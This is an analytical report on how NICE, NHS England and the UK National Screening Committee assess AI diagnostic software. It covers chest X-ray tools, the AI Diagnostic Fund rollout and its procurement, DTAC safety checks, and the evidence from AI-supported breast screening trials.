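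Economists often have to estimate the number of people who benefit as well. Few trials of diagnostic tests follow patients until the final outcome, so NICE combines different studies. One might measure how many extra cancers the tool detects, and another how much longer people live when doctors treat the disease early. This approach is reasonable, but patients won't gain the estimated QALYs if the tool doesn't lead to earlier treatment in a real hospital.

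### Chest X-rays: 14 products and little relevant evidence

An AI product can reach a NICE assessment before anyone has studied it in the setting where the NHS wants to use it. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer*, published on 28 September 2023, covered 14 products. Eleven were Class IIa devices and three were Class IIb, so device law required an outside organisation to review each manufacturer's compliance. But NICE's reviewers found no relevant evidence for ten of the 14.

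The committee wanted to know whether a radiologist or radiographer would do better with the software than without it when reading X-rays of patients sent by GPs. The original review found no published studies of that group. The reviewers then widened their criteria and found 11 studies, all of which looked back at old cases:

- Six compared specialists using the software with specialists working alone, but it was unclear who had referred the patients.
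- Five compared the software alone with specialists alone, and only one of these was confined to patients referred by GPs.

The source of the patients matters because most people GPs send for a chest X-ray do not have lung cancer. Hospital patients may have more disease, and at a later stage, when it is easier to see. Many of the studies were also small. Some left out poor images or small nodules, which probably made the software's task easier than it would be in a clinic.

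Only two of the studies, both of a product called Red dot, reported accuracy in detecting lung cancer itself. One found that sensitivity was significantly higher with the software. The studies of nodule detection found no significant differences in accuracy, and neither of the two studies of reading time showed that the software made specialists faster. Red dot, the only product with UK evidence on detecting lung cancer, has since left the UK market, and NICE removed it from the guidance in February 2025.

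NICE concluded that more research was needed and that the NHS should not use the software to make clinical decisions outside research. Hospitals that already had it could keep using it only as part of a proper evaluation, with a clinician reviewing every X-ray. The committee saw most promise in software that identifies normal X-rays with high confidence, because specialists could then concentrate on the others. But it worried that a clinician told that an image was normal might look less carefully.

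The committee asked for studies that follow new patients referred by GPs and measure:

- how accurately clinicians detect cancer and identify normal X-rays when they use the software
- how many more or fewer people have CT scans
- how long reporting and diagnosis take
- what the software costs and saves
- how often the software fails or rejects an image

NICE also wanted evidence on people whose X-rays are hard to take or interpret, including those with scoliosis or severe obesity. If the software often rejected their images, any benefit would go mainly to other patients.

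### NICE's other verdicts

NICE has reached different conclusions about other uses of AI.

| Use | Date of guidance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and measuring lung nodules on CT | July 2023 | More research needed |
| Outlining organs for radiotherapy | September 2023 | Conditional use of nine products |
| Reading chest X-rays | September 2023 | Research only |
| Reading brain CT after a suspected stroke | January 2024 | More research needed |
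| Detecting fractures on X-rays | January 2025 | Conditional use of four products |
| Assessing skin lesions | May 2025 | Conditional use of DERM, and more research on a second product |

Differences in risk may explain part of this pattern. A specialist checks radiotherapy outlines before treatment and can correct a bad one. If software misses a faint cancer on a chest X-ray, nothing on the screen draws attention to the mistake. A fracture can go unnoticed in the same way, but missing one usually does less harm than missing lung cancer.

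For lung nodules, the missing evidence included how the competing products compared in screening. For stroke, the main gap, similar to the one for chest X-rays, was in evidence on how well doctors perform with the software's help, which studies of the software alone can't show.

NICE has continued to make conditional recommendations since then. In late 2025 it consulted on a draft that would let hospitals use AI to look for growths during a colonoscopy while evidence was collected, according to Healthcare Management's *NICE conditionally recommends AI tools that spot warning signs of bowel cancer* (2025).

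In *NICE EVALUATIONS OF AI AND DIGITAL TECHNOLOGIES*, Harmala, Unwin and colleagues at NICE counted 33 evaluations by the organisation from 2010 to 2026, covering 236 AI and other digital products. Of these evaluations, 28 used the early-use process and six were still under way. NICE recommended conditional or routine use of at least one product in 23 of the 27 evaluations with published results. In 15 of the 27, it listed better evidence of effectiveness as essential, either because nobody had compared the product with standard care or because the studies had been too short.

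### Whether conditional approval lets weak products spread

These figures support the objection that, under early value assessment, NICE often lets hospitals use a product before anyone has established how well it works. A busy buyer may notice the recommendation but overlook the condition attached to it. Once a hospital has signed a contract, connected the software and trained its staff, it may be reluctant to remove the product, even if later results are disappointing. The company also has a financial interest in the results of the research it must arrange.

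The count by Harmala and colleagues does not show how serious the problem is, because a topic with ten products counts as positive even if NICE recommended only one of them. The manual also says that hospitals should use a conditionally recommended product only while the planned evidence is being gathered. To enforce this, NICE can withdraw its recommendation, but because its guidance is advisory, it can't make a hospital switch the software off.

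Supporters of early access can reply that some evidence can be gathered only by using a tool. In the AI Award, for example, clinicians largely ignored a chest-imaging tool, a problem that researchers could find only in working hospitals. Also, if a product works, patients miss out on the benefit while NICE waits for proof.

This reply is right about effects on staff and services but weaker for accuracy, which a hospital can measure in silent mode without affecting any patient's care. It also does not justify making a product available everywhere at once. NICE's "more research" verdict allows researchers to study a tool in a few hospitals and use others as a comparison.

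Wide adoption can weaken the evidence, as it did in the e-Stroke study when most of the comparison hospitals also acquired stroke AI. Conditional approval would be easier to defend if hospitals adopted a product in stages, ideally as part of a stepped-wedge trial.

### Whether the promised evidence has arrived

The largest new study is LungIMPACT, a randomised trial of AI for chest X-rays. NICE's committee noted in 2023 that the trial might provide useful evidence, and Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* now summarises the results. The trial covered 93,326 X-rays at five NHS trusts and tested whether patients would get a diagnosis sooner if AI moved suspicious images to the front of the queue.

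| Median time | With AI prioritisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray to radiologist's report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| X-ray to urgent CT scan | 6 days | 7 days |
| X-ray to lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |

Radiologists reported X-rays sooner, but the small differences in the time to an urgent CT scan and to diagnosis could easily be due to chance. The two groups also had similar cancer stages at diagnosis and started treatment at similar times. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, said "the bottleneck isn't the reporting". Patients still had to wait for a scan, a clinic appointment and a meeting of specialists. The NHS standard is a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, and the typical wait for an urgent scan was about twice that in both groups.

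The trial is strong evidence against one of the main arguments for the software, that faster reports alone would lead to earlier diagnosis. An economist who assumed this would have overestimated the benefit. The researchers recommend redesigning the service so that a suspicious X-ray automatically leads to a CT booking and a specialist referral. AI might save more time in such a service, but the trial did not test that.

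It also did not test whether AI helps radiologists find more cancers. Of the 558 patients with lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the AI had flagged but the radiologist had not. They waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both had judged the X-ray abnormal. Some of the 53 might have been diagnosed earlier if someone had followed up the AI's alert. But the AI and the radiologists disagreed about roughly 28,000 X-rays, so a hospital that investigated every disagreement would have had much extra work for each cancer found.

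NHS England's £21 million fund should produce more evidence on chest X-rays. NICE says that evaluations at the funded trusts are meant to fill the gaps in its guidance. If the trusts carry them out, the fund is easier to reconcile with the research-only verdict. The slow installation of the tools has probably delayed the results.

For stroke, the e-Stroke study appeared nearly two years after NICE's guidance. It provides evidence on whether more patients receive treatment, but much less on long-term recovery. For radiotherapy, the interviews by Baeza and colleagues add some evidence on staff time.

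NICE was still revising the evidence plan for skin-lesion tools in March 2026, ten months after publishing the guidance. On the standard three-year timetable, the evidence on skin lesions and fractures is due in 2028, and the evidence on radiotherapy would have been due in September 2026. Harmala and colleagues do not report how many products with a conditional recommendation later received a routine one, which would be the most direct measure of whether the process produces the evidence it is meant to.

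## What NHS buyers and hospitals must check before switching a tool on

Whatever NICE concludes about an AI tool, a trust that wants to use it must still check whether it can connect the tool safely to its computers and whether its staff can use it properly. In England this means checking the manufacturer's DTAC form, writing a clinical safety case and, if the trust has the people and the data, testing the tool on its own patients' images. The best evidence on how this works in practice comes from the AI Diagnostic Fund, the £21 million NHS England programme that paid for chest-imaging AI in 66 trusts.

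### The five parts of DTAC

The manufacturer fills in the DTAC form and attaches supporting documents, and the buyer's specialists check them. NHS England suggests who should review each part. The middle column below gives an example of what a trust would want to know about software that reads chest X-rays.

| Part | Example for a chest X-ray tool | Suggested reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical safety | How could the software harm a patient, and what has the manufacturer done about it? | Clinical safety officer or engineer |
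| Data protection | Where do the X-rays go, and who can see them? | Information governance officer or manager |
| Technical security | Could an attacker use the software to get into the hospital's network? | Cyber security manager or technical architect |
| Interoperability | Can it take images from the hospital's existing systems and send results back? | Technical architect, business analyst or clinician with IT expertise |
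| Usability and accessibility | Can all staff, including those with disabilities, use it without making mistakes? | Technical architect or business analyst |

The list of suggested usability reviewers does not include a clinician. This is a weakness for an AI tool, because how a result appears on screen can affect how carefully a doctor looks at the scan. The list only gives examples, so a trust can add a radiologist.

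DTAC applies to software that patients or staff use, including AI tools that are medical devices and tools that help run the service. It excludes general office software and programs built into equipment such as CT scanners. A hospital team that builds its own tool must meet the same standards, and must also supply a completed form if it offers the tool to other hospitals, even free of charge.

Manufacturers must keep an up-to-date form for each version of a product, and buyers should reassess anything an upgrade changes. This is a larger commitment for AI than for most software, because a retrained model can behave differently even if the product's screens look the same.

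NHS England released a shorter form on 24 February 2026 and told everyone to stop using the old one by 6 April. It no longer requires the clinical safety officer named on the form to have taken a particular NHS training course. The new form has 25% fewer questions, partly because NHS England removed those that duplicated other paperwork. Suppliers whose products have access to patient data or NHS systems also complete the Data Security and Protection Toolkit, and makers of medical devices complete a Pre-Acquisition Questionnaire. A trust buying an AI device may therefore need to look at all three, so its workload has probably fallen by less than a quarter.

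DTAC does not require proof that patients do better with the product. The closest requirement is that makers of medical devices show they have a UKCA mark or an equivalent. A Class I manufacturer can apply the mark itself, so a tool could satisfy DTAC without anyone outside the company having read its clinical evidence.

The AI and Digital Regulations Service says DTAC covers minimum requirements for use in the NHS and NICE's Evidence Standards Framework covers clinical and cost effectiveness, and it advises buyers to use both. But NHS England tells developers that buyers who see a satisfactory DTAC form will feel assured that the product is "safe and effective", which is more than DTAC's five parts justify. A trust short of time may complete DTAC, which it can hardly avoid, and skip the optional NICE framework that deals with benefit.

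### The two clinical safety standards

The clinical safety part of the form relies on DCB0129, the standard for manufacturers. A manufacturer has to identify how its product could harm patients, assess each risk and show what it has done to reduce that risk. It records the hazards in a log and sets out its reasoning in a clinical safety case. If it sells software and hardware together, the safety case has to cover the combination.

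The manufacturer cannot know everything about the hospitals that will use its product. One hospital may show the AI's output only to radiologists, while another lets junior doctors in the emergency department see it at night. DCB0160, the standard for adopters, covers these local risks. The trust has to check that the manufacturer has met DCB0129, appoint competent people to manage the risks, and plan for the product's maintenance and eventual withdrawal. The AI and Digital Regulations Service tells organisations not to adopt technology that doesn't meet the standards.

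Both standards were still binding and under review when NHS England last updated its DTAC guidance in early 2026. NHS England plans to update DTAC again to match any changes to the standards.

### Working one hazard through the log

Suppose a trust uses an AI tool on 60,000 chest X-rays a year from its wards and emergency department, and 300 of them show a collapsed lung. The tool detects 90% of these and misses 30. The hazard is that a doctor sees "no abnormality" on the screen, looks less carefully at the X-ray and sends the patient home.

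The trust rates severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two. These numbers are invented, and a real trust might use a different scale. Most patients would survive the delay but some would suffer serious harm, so the trust rates severity 4. It estimates that doctors who see the AI's result first would overlook 12 of the 30 cases, or one a month. That is a likelihood of 4 on its scale, so the score is 16.

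As a control, the trust then requires doctors to record their own finding before they open the AI's result. If they overlook only three of the 30, the likelihood falls to 3 and the score to 12. Severity stays the same, because the control does not help a patient whose collapsed lung both the tool and the doctor miss.

If the trust accepts nothing above 10, it needs another control, such as having a radiologist check every image within 24 hours and recall any patient with a missed collapse. The first doctor would make as many mistakes as before, but those patients would be treated sooner.

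| Controls in place | Cases the first doctor overlooks each year | Severity | Likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Doctor records a finding first | 3 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Doctor records a finding first, and a radiologist checks within 24 hours | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The scores depend on estimates, so they are less precise than they look. The 90% figure may come from the manufacturer's own test at other hospitals. The estimate of three overlooked cases is probably too low, because a collapse faint enough for the software to miss may also be hard for a doctor to see.

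The log also leaves out the tool's benefits. If doctors working without the tool missed 10% of all 300 collapsed lungs, they would miss 30 a year. With the tool, they could miss only three if they acted on every correct alert. A tool may therefore make patients safer despite a worrying score, or do nothing for them despite a low one.

Local assessments can reveal hazards that a manufacturer would probably miss. Ramsay and colleagues reported in 2025 that staff at one AI Diagnostic Fund site realised they could not restrict access to the AI's results to trained staff. The site decided to keep a log of who had completed the training. This was workable in radiology, but it would be much harder in an emergency department, where more people use the system and staff change more often.

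### How the networks chose their suppliers

The 2025 study by Ramsay and colleagues covered ten of the 12 regional imaging networks in the programme and drew on interviews, documents and 57 observations of meetings and training. The team's full report, *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026), uses the same fieldwork and adds a review of 114 earlier studies. It gives the number of networks as 11, perhaps because one joined late.

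Each network scored the bids on quality and price, and some added criteria such as social value. Quality counted for 40% to 80% of the marks and price for 20% to 50%. The winning bids ranked between first and third on quality, but as low as seventh on price. Sixteen suppliers bid across the ten networks. One won in six networks and another in three, while the tenth network was still choosing. The first was presumably Annalise.ai, whose announcement, *Transformational AI diagnostic tool made available to radiologists*, names it as the preferred provider of six networks.

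Putting quality ahead of price made sense if the panels could measure quality. Some panels judged the bids on documents alone, and others also watched suppliers' presentations. Panel members complained that there was too much material, some of it too technical, and that suppliers had rarely adapted their plans to local IT systems. Some networks asked members to score only the sections in their own field, which reduced the reading but left fewer people with a view of the whole bid. All the networks considered equality, but it rarely changed the result, and some interviewees saw it as "box-ticking".

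The researchers do not describe any network running the competing products on the same set of X-rays, though such a test could have been valuable. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* describes a 2026 study by Maiter and colleagues that compared commercial products for detecting lung cancer on chest X-rays. The products often flagged different patients. Some found more tumours than radiologists did, but often raised many more false alarms. A panel can't reliably discover such differences from the suppliers' own documents.

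Every network received queries from unsuccessful suppliers. Some only wanted advice for their next bid, but others alleged bias or brought legal challenges, which slowed contract signing.

### Installation against the plan

NHS England expected trusts to start using the tools about a month after signing contracts. In the three networks the researchers studied most closely, this took between two and nine months.

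| | Contracts signed | Tools in clinical use |
|---|---|---|
| NHS England's plan | November 2023 | December 2023 |
| First network | March 2024 | September to December 2024 |
| Second network | May 2024 | July to December 2024 |
| Third network | September 2024 | January 2025 |

By November 2024, nearly a year after the planned start, 24 of the 66 trusts were using the tools. The number had reached 64 by July 2026, exceeding an original target of 40 to 50, according to Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), an article by the consultancy KPMG about an interview with Rob Dale, NHS England's head of AI diagnostics.

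An earlier project suggests that the one-month plan was never realistic. *Greater Manchester Chest X-Ray AI Pilot Project* (Bramley, Evison and colleagues, 2024) describes a regional pilot that began in July 2022 and needed six months of preparation before six months of evaluation in live services. NHS England could have known about that preparation when it launched the fund in the summer of 2023.

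Much of the delay arose because trusts use different systems to store scans and manage radiologists' work, so engineers often had to connect the same tool separately in each one. One network had already standardised its systems and avoided most of this. Another used the programme to move its trusts to a common system, which may help with later tools but delayed this one.

Trusts also had their own rules for approving a new product, with different committees and templates for clinical safety and data protection. Many could not or would not process a form in another trust's format. Some committees met so rarely that completed applications had to wait. At one trust, the clinical safety officer reviewed the hazards during an extended project meeting, which sped up approval.

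Trusts with a dedicated project manager got through this more easily. Elsewhere, clinicians and IT staff did the work on top of their usual jobs.

The approvals led to different arrangements for similar software. Seven of the ten networks planned to let radiologists and radiographers see the AI's results, one restricted them to radiologists, and one opened them to all clinical staff. Some networks planned posters or leaflets for patients, while two did not intend to tell patients about the AI. NHS England had left that decision to each trust. Who sees the results matters more for safety, because a radiologist is more likely than a junior doctor to notice when the software is wrong.

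### Use, impact and cost

The delays prevented the researchers from studying the tools in use during the first phase of their work. *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics* (Ramsay, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for the second phase, which was to examine three trusts in depth and up to nine in less detail. For the in-depth sites, the researchers looked for trusts that were likely to have usable data. This was sensible, but the findings on impact may come from trusts that were better organised than most.

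The Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), written by three of the researchers, summarises the results. The trusts used AI to support clinicians' decisions and move suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue. Where the researchers could measure it, the AI prioritised about 90% of the images that were highly suspicious for cancer. Images with suspected cancer were more likely than less urgent ones to have a report within 24 hours. Staff generally liked the tools and found them reassuring.

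Results later in patients' care were inconsistent. After introducing AI, some trusts called more people back for further tests and others called back fewer, and the researchers could not establish why. Outcomes were better in trusts without major shortages of CT scanning.

The economists found that AI lowered overall costs and slightly improved health, compared with the period just before each trust introduced it. A product that does both is good value under any cost-effectiveness threshold. But the gain in quality-adjusted life years was "negligible", so the case for the tools depends on the savings, which are uncertain because trusts gathered their cost data afterwards and left gaps. Some trusts had also moved clinicians or IT staff from their normal work onto the project, which has a cost even when there is no invoice for it.

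NHS England's own figures are more impressive. According to Civil Service World, the fund's tools have helped review 3.2 million chest X-rays. Reporting time fell from about eight days to four for abnormal X-rays and from five days to four for all X-rays.

NHS England deserves credit for releasing money to trusts only after they had supplied baseline data, which many AI Lab projects lacked. But the before-and-after figures have no comparison group, and the tools were not the only change. In their 2026 report, Ramsay and colleagues describe networks that standardised their reporting codes or reorganised their reporting services at about the same time. Some of these changes were reducing backlogs before the AI was switched on.

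Reports for some patients may also have become slower without this showing in the figures. If the figures are simple averages and more than a quarter of the X-rays were abnormal, reports on the normal ones must have taken longer than before. At least one service had reorganised its reporting to prevent this.

The LungIMPACT trial provides better evidence on prioritisation. It found that putting suspicious X-rays first sped up reports but not diagnoses. The trial paper, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026), recommends against using AI to reorder the queue of X-rays requested by GPs. Eight of the ten networks in the fund had planned to use AI for prioritisation, though not always for GPs' patients.

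Over half of the trial's X-rays came from one trust, Leicester, so the results might not apply everywhere. But the main explanation, that patients still wait for CT scans and appointments after the X-ray is reported, fits the Nuffield Trust's finding that trusts with enough CT capacity did better. A trust with a long wait for CT should probably shorten that wait before it pays for faster X-ray reports.

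The evaluation also found that one site's supplier went bankrupt and the trust had to stop using the tool. None of DTAC's five parts covers this commercial risk.

### Testing a tool on a hospital's own images

Before live use, a hospital can validate the tool on the hospital's own past X-rays, a step also called *local acceptance testing*. Staff compare the tool's results with what doctors later learned about the patients and count the images the tool rejects. The hospital can then run the tool on new X-rays in silent mode, which some trusts in the programme called "shadow mode", and check that results reach the right place at the right time.

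Trusts in the fund did both types of test. The published descriptions suggest they were mainly checking whether images and results moved correctly between systems. This check is essential, but it does not show how many cancers the tool would miss.

Measuring missed cancers is hard because few of the patients have the disease. The margin of error for a percentage is roughly:

margin of error = 1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

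Here *p* is the true proportion and *n* is the number of cases. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs about 138 cancer cases. In LungIMPACT, about six patients had lung cancer for every 1,000 X-rays, so the hospital would have to test roughly 23,000 images. If it accepted a margin of ten points, it would still need about 5,800. It would need far more images to find out whether the tool worked equally well for each ethnic group.

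| What the hospital wants to know | Cases needed | Chest X-rays needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for lung cancer, within 5 points | 138 cancers | About 23,000 |
| Sensitivity for lung cancer, within 10 points | 35 cancers | About 5,800 |
| Share of X-rays the tool flags, within 3 points | 900 X-rays | About 900 |

(The last row assumes that the tool flags about 30% of images.)

A large trust may take 23,000 chest X-rays in a few months, so it has plenty of images for a test, but finding out which patients had cancer is harder. The original X-ray reports are not reliable enough for this, because the radiologist may have missed a tumour. If the software then detected it, a test that treats the report as correct would count the detection as a false alarm. When experts reviewed the LungIMPACT X-rays on which the AI and the radiology reports disagreed, they found something that needed action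 in 24% of them.

The hospital therefore has to link its X-rays to later scans, biopsies or cancer registrations, and allow enough time for missed cancers to be diagnosed. Many trusts cannot do this. According to the 2026 report, linked data do not exist everywhere, and trusts also need analysts to work with them. Seven of the ten networks struggled even to provide the baseline figures that NHS England required. Sherlaw-Johnson, one of the evaluators, told the Nuffield Trust that the most surprising finding was how poorly equipped many trusts were to monitor the tools. NHS England had apparently not considered trusts' ability to do so when it chose which sites to fund.

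Networks can adjust the tool's cut-off during early use to control the number of extra CT scans. Once they do, any sensitivity the hospital measured at the old cut-off no longer applies.

Small local tests are still worth doing. Running the tool on 900 X-rays can show whether it rejects images from an old scanner, and whether it would flag more patients than the CT service could handle. It cannot establish the tool's sensitivity, because only five or six of the patients are likely to have lung cancer.

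### Whether trusts should repeat one another's checks

In this programme, nine networks bought one of two products and dozens of trusts then reviewed much the same documents, so the complaint about duplication is understandable. A supplier's data protection arrangements and defences against hackers don't change from one hospital to the next. If 40 trusts each spend a day of a specialist's time on the same file, the 40th review is unlikely to find much that the others missed. Meanwhile, patients wait for a tool that may help them, and small suppliers have to answer the same questions repeatedly.

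Supporters of local checks can point out that a trust may have older scanners, sicker patients or fewer radiologists than the hospitals where the manufacturer tested its product. The hazard with untrained users came from the way one site's computers controlled access, and a national reviewer would probably have missed it. If hospitals rely on one central review, a mistake in that review also affects every hospital.

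These arguments mostly concern different checks. Local differences are a good reason for each trust to test its IT connections, count the alerts and write its own hazard log, but not to insist on its own template or review the manufacturer's security certificates from scratch. Accuracy can also vary between hospitals, but most cannot measure it well alone, so they would learn more by pooling their images. Twenty trusts that each tested 1,200 X-rays to the same plan would together have enough cancers to measure sensitivity to within about five percentage points, and some indication of whether results were much worse on certain scanners.

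A lead trust can assess a product against DTAC on behalf of others, but each organisation that uses the product still has a legal duty to ensure that it meets the requirements. NHS England suggests that the other trusts take part in the lead trust's assessment or review its documents. A cautious safety officer may reasonably want to do more, since the officer's own trust is responsible if something goes wrong.

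NHS England has started to reduce the repetition. It tells buyers to accept the standard DTAC form instead of writing their own versions, which it says create "additional barriers and delays". Buyers can still ask questions that the form does not cover. In the AI Diagnostic Fund, NHS England gave networks a template for their specifications, held weekly meetings, and expected trusts that were further ahead to share their documents with the rest. Dale says this made installation faster, which is plausible, although some trusts still rejected other trusts' forms.

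NHS England is still only exploring two larger changes. One is a central store of DTAC documents, so that manufacturers would not have to send the same file to every buyer. The other is a national certification scheme, which would replace some of the buyers' own checks. Private companies already offer to assess products against DTAC, but NHS England does not endorse their schemes. It also hopes to remove more of the DTAC questions that overlap with device law for products in Class IIa or above, which an approved body has already examined.

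A certificate based on DTAC as it stands would save time but would not show buyers whether a tool benefits patients. For that, the scheme would need to include evidence of effectiveness, perhaps from NICE or from a shared test on NHS images. *Making rapid evaluation of AI in health care a reality* (Ereira, 2026) describes work by the Health Foundation, a charity, on evaluating AI tools more quickly, which could help supply this evidence.

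DHSC is also trying to reduce the technical work. NICE reported that the department was piloting an AI Deployment Platform in two imaging networks, through which hospitals could use several imaging tools. Once a hospital had connected its systems to the platform, it could presumably add another tool with less effort. The pilot also includes a way to monitor the tools after installation, which many trusts in the fund could not do well alone.

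Meanwhile, the government is paying for more of these tools. It announced new investment in June 2026 (Department of Health and Social Care, *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, 2026). Unless the shared checks are in place first, the trusts that receive the money will have to do most of this work themselves.

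## AI in breast screening and the demand for trials

An NHS trust can buy AI that reads chest X-rays once the product has passed the usual checks. AI that reads mammograms, the breast X-rays taken in screening, must also satisfy the UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC). The committee advises ministers and the NHS in all four UK countries on which screening programmes to run and how to run them. It has not recommended AI for reading mammograms. A British trial called EDITH, which began recruiting in November 2026 and plans to include almost 700,000 women, should provide much of the evidence the committee has asked for.

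### Why screening has its own gatekeeper

Screening services invite people who feel well, and most of them have no disease. According to Zhang's (2026) report on the trial's launch, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, the UK screens about 2.1 million women a year for breast cancer, and fewer than 1% of the mammograms show signs of it. A small rise in false alarms therefore affects many people. If AI caused services to recall two more women in every 1,000, about 4,200 more women a year would need further tests.

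Screening can also cause overdiagnosis, which means finding a real cancer that would never have produced symptoms. A false alarm usually ends when further tests find nothing, but a woman with an overdiagnosed cancer may have surgery and radiotherapy, and neither she nor her doctors can tell that she did not need them. Software that is very good at spotting faint abnormalities might increase overdiagnosis, yet every such case would count as a success in a test of accuracy.

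The UK National Screening Committee's *Guidance on evaluating AI for use in breast screening* (2022) warned that unnecessary treatment and anxiety could shift the balance between the benefits and harms of screening. The committee's *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* separates changes that find roughly the same range of disease as the existing test from changes that find a different range. Changes that find a different range need a fresh assessment of benefits and harms, so a company cannot satisfy the committee just by showing that its software finds more cancers.

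### Two readers, and where AI could fit

The NHS invites women for a mammogram every three years from the age of 50 until they turn 71. Two trained experts read each one. If they disagree about whether to recall the woman, a third expert or a panel decides, a step called *arbitration*.

Double reading uses a lot of scarce staff time. The UK has 29% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs, and about a quarter of breast radiologists are likely to retire within five years, according to Royal College of Radiologists figures cited in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026). Some services already send mammograms elsewhere for reading.

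AI could join this process at several points.

| Use of AI | How it works | Possible gain | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reader | One human and the AI read each mammogram | Nearly halves human reading | More arbitration if the AI flags many normal images |
| Triage | The AI scores each mammogram first, and only those with high scores get two human readers | Saves time on low-risk images | A reader who sees a low score may look less carefully |
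| Safety net | Two humans read as now, then the AI checks for missed cancers | May find more cancers | Saves no reading time and may increase recalls |
| Sole reader | The AI replaces both humans | Saves the most staff time | No human looks at most images |

The radiation regulations currently rule out the last option, because a qualified human has to be responsible for the clinical evaluation of an X-ray.

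The amount of arbitration matters in all of these designs, because settling frequent disagreements between an AI second reader and the human takes up some of the time saved. Arbitrators may also overrule the AI when it is right. Fiona Gilbert, a Cambridge radiologist who co-leads EDITH, said that research on Google's AI would help the trial decide how to handle mammograms that the AI flags but a human considers normal, according to Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*.

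### What the UK NSC has asked for

The UK National Screening Committee commissioned a review of the evidence in 2021. According to the committee's *More work to do before we know if AI is safe* (2021), the review showed that humans were still better than the technology at spotting possible cancers. The final version of the review is *Use of artificial intelligence for mammographic image analysis in breast cancer screening* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2022). On the basis of that review, the UK government recorded that the evidence was "insufficient in quality and quantity" to recommend AI for classifying mammograms.

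The software and the research have both changed a lot since then, so the review is a poor guide to how accurate current products are. But the committee also wanted to know how staff would interact with AI and how AI would affect women's health, which tests on stored images can't show. In the UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC sponsors new research into use of AI in breast screening* (2023), it backed a prospective study, which follows women as they are screened, to answer both questions. *UK National Screening Committee's approach to reviewing evidence on artificial intelligence* also stresses maintaining or improving specificity, which protects healthy women from needless recalls.

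The committee said in 2023 that it would update its formal position when published research materially changed the evidence and it had the resources. It has apparently not done so yet, and the 2021 conclusion remains in place.

The NHS had also arranged its own study of AI in breast screening, the AI Award's evaluation of Mia. Hill and Roadevin wrote that there were no prospective data comparing ways of using AI in UK breast screening, so they used Swedish data. If the Mia study produced figures that could inform a national decision, they are not easy to find.

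### The Swedish trial

The best evidence so far comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Gommers and colleagues published its main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* in January 2026. In one group, AI scored each mammogram for cancer risk. Radiologists read most of these mammograms once and the highest-scoring ones twice, with the AI's marks to help them. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

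Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. Specificity was the same in both. In the interim results, radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

The remaining cancers were *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next appointment. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial still met its main goal of showing that AI-supported reading was non-inferior, meaning that it did not lead to appreciably more interval cancers.

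### Why interval cancers matter more than detection

A higher detection rate can mean that screening is finding dangerous cancers sooner or that it is finding more harmless ones. Interval cancers help to distinguish the two because they have grown enough to cause symptoms within a few years. A fall in their number is therefore good evidence that screening has caught some dangerous cancers.

The Swedish percentages can be turned into numbers of cancers. If the two groups were the same size, then for every 100 cancers diagnosed in the group without AI, the results were approximately:

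| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 74 | 95 |
| Interval cancers | 26 | 23 |
| All cancers | 100 | 118 |

The figures in the right-hand column can be calculated from the others. Interval cancers fell by 12%, from 26.2 to 23.1. If the 23.1 were the 19.5% of cancers that screening missed, the total was 23.1 ÷ 0.195 ≈ 118.

AI-supported screening therefore found about 21 more cancers but prevented only about three interval cancers. If all of the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, only about five interval cancers would have remained. Most of the other 18 would presumably have appeared at a later screening or afterwards, or never have caused trouble. Finding a cancer early may well help if it would have appeared later, since a smaller tumour is often easier to treat, but finding one that would never have caused trouble only does harm. The trial has not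 followed the women for long enough to show how many of each there were.

The rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, somewhat overstates the software's benefit. Sensitivity is the share of all diagnosed cancers that were found at screening, so every overdiagnosed cancer raises it.

### How EDITH works

The universities of Warwick and Cambridge lead EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), and the National Institute for Health and Care Research funds it. The government announcement *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* (February 2025) puts the cost at £11 million, while CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) puts it at £10 million. Sian Taylor-Phillips of Warwick, one of the leaders, also worked on the review that the committee commissioned in 2021.

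The trial's entry in a public register, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres. It randomises clinic days, so the women who attend a centre on the same day have their mammograms read in the same way. There are three arms of equal size:

- **Standard care:** two human experts read each mammogram.
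- **AI as second reader:** one expert reads the mammogram, then the AI looks for cancers that the expert may have missed.
- **AI as triage:** the AI reads first. One expert reads the mammogram if the score is low, and two read it if the score is high. The experts can see the AI's result.

Humans arbitrate disagreements in every arm. In the triage arm, any mammogram with a very high score also goes to arbitration, even if the readers see nothing wrong. Women learn about the study from their invitation letter and take part unless they opt out.

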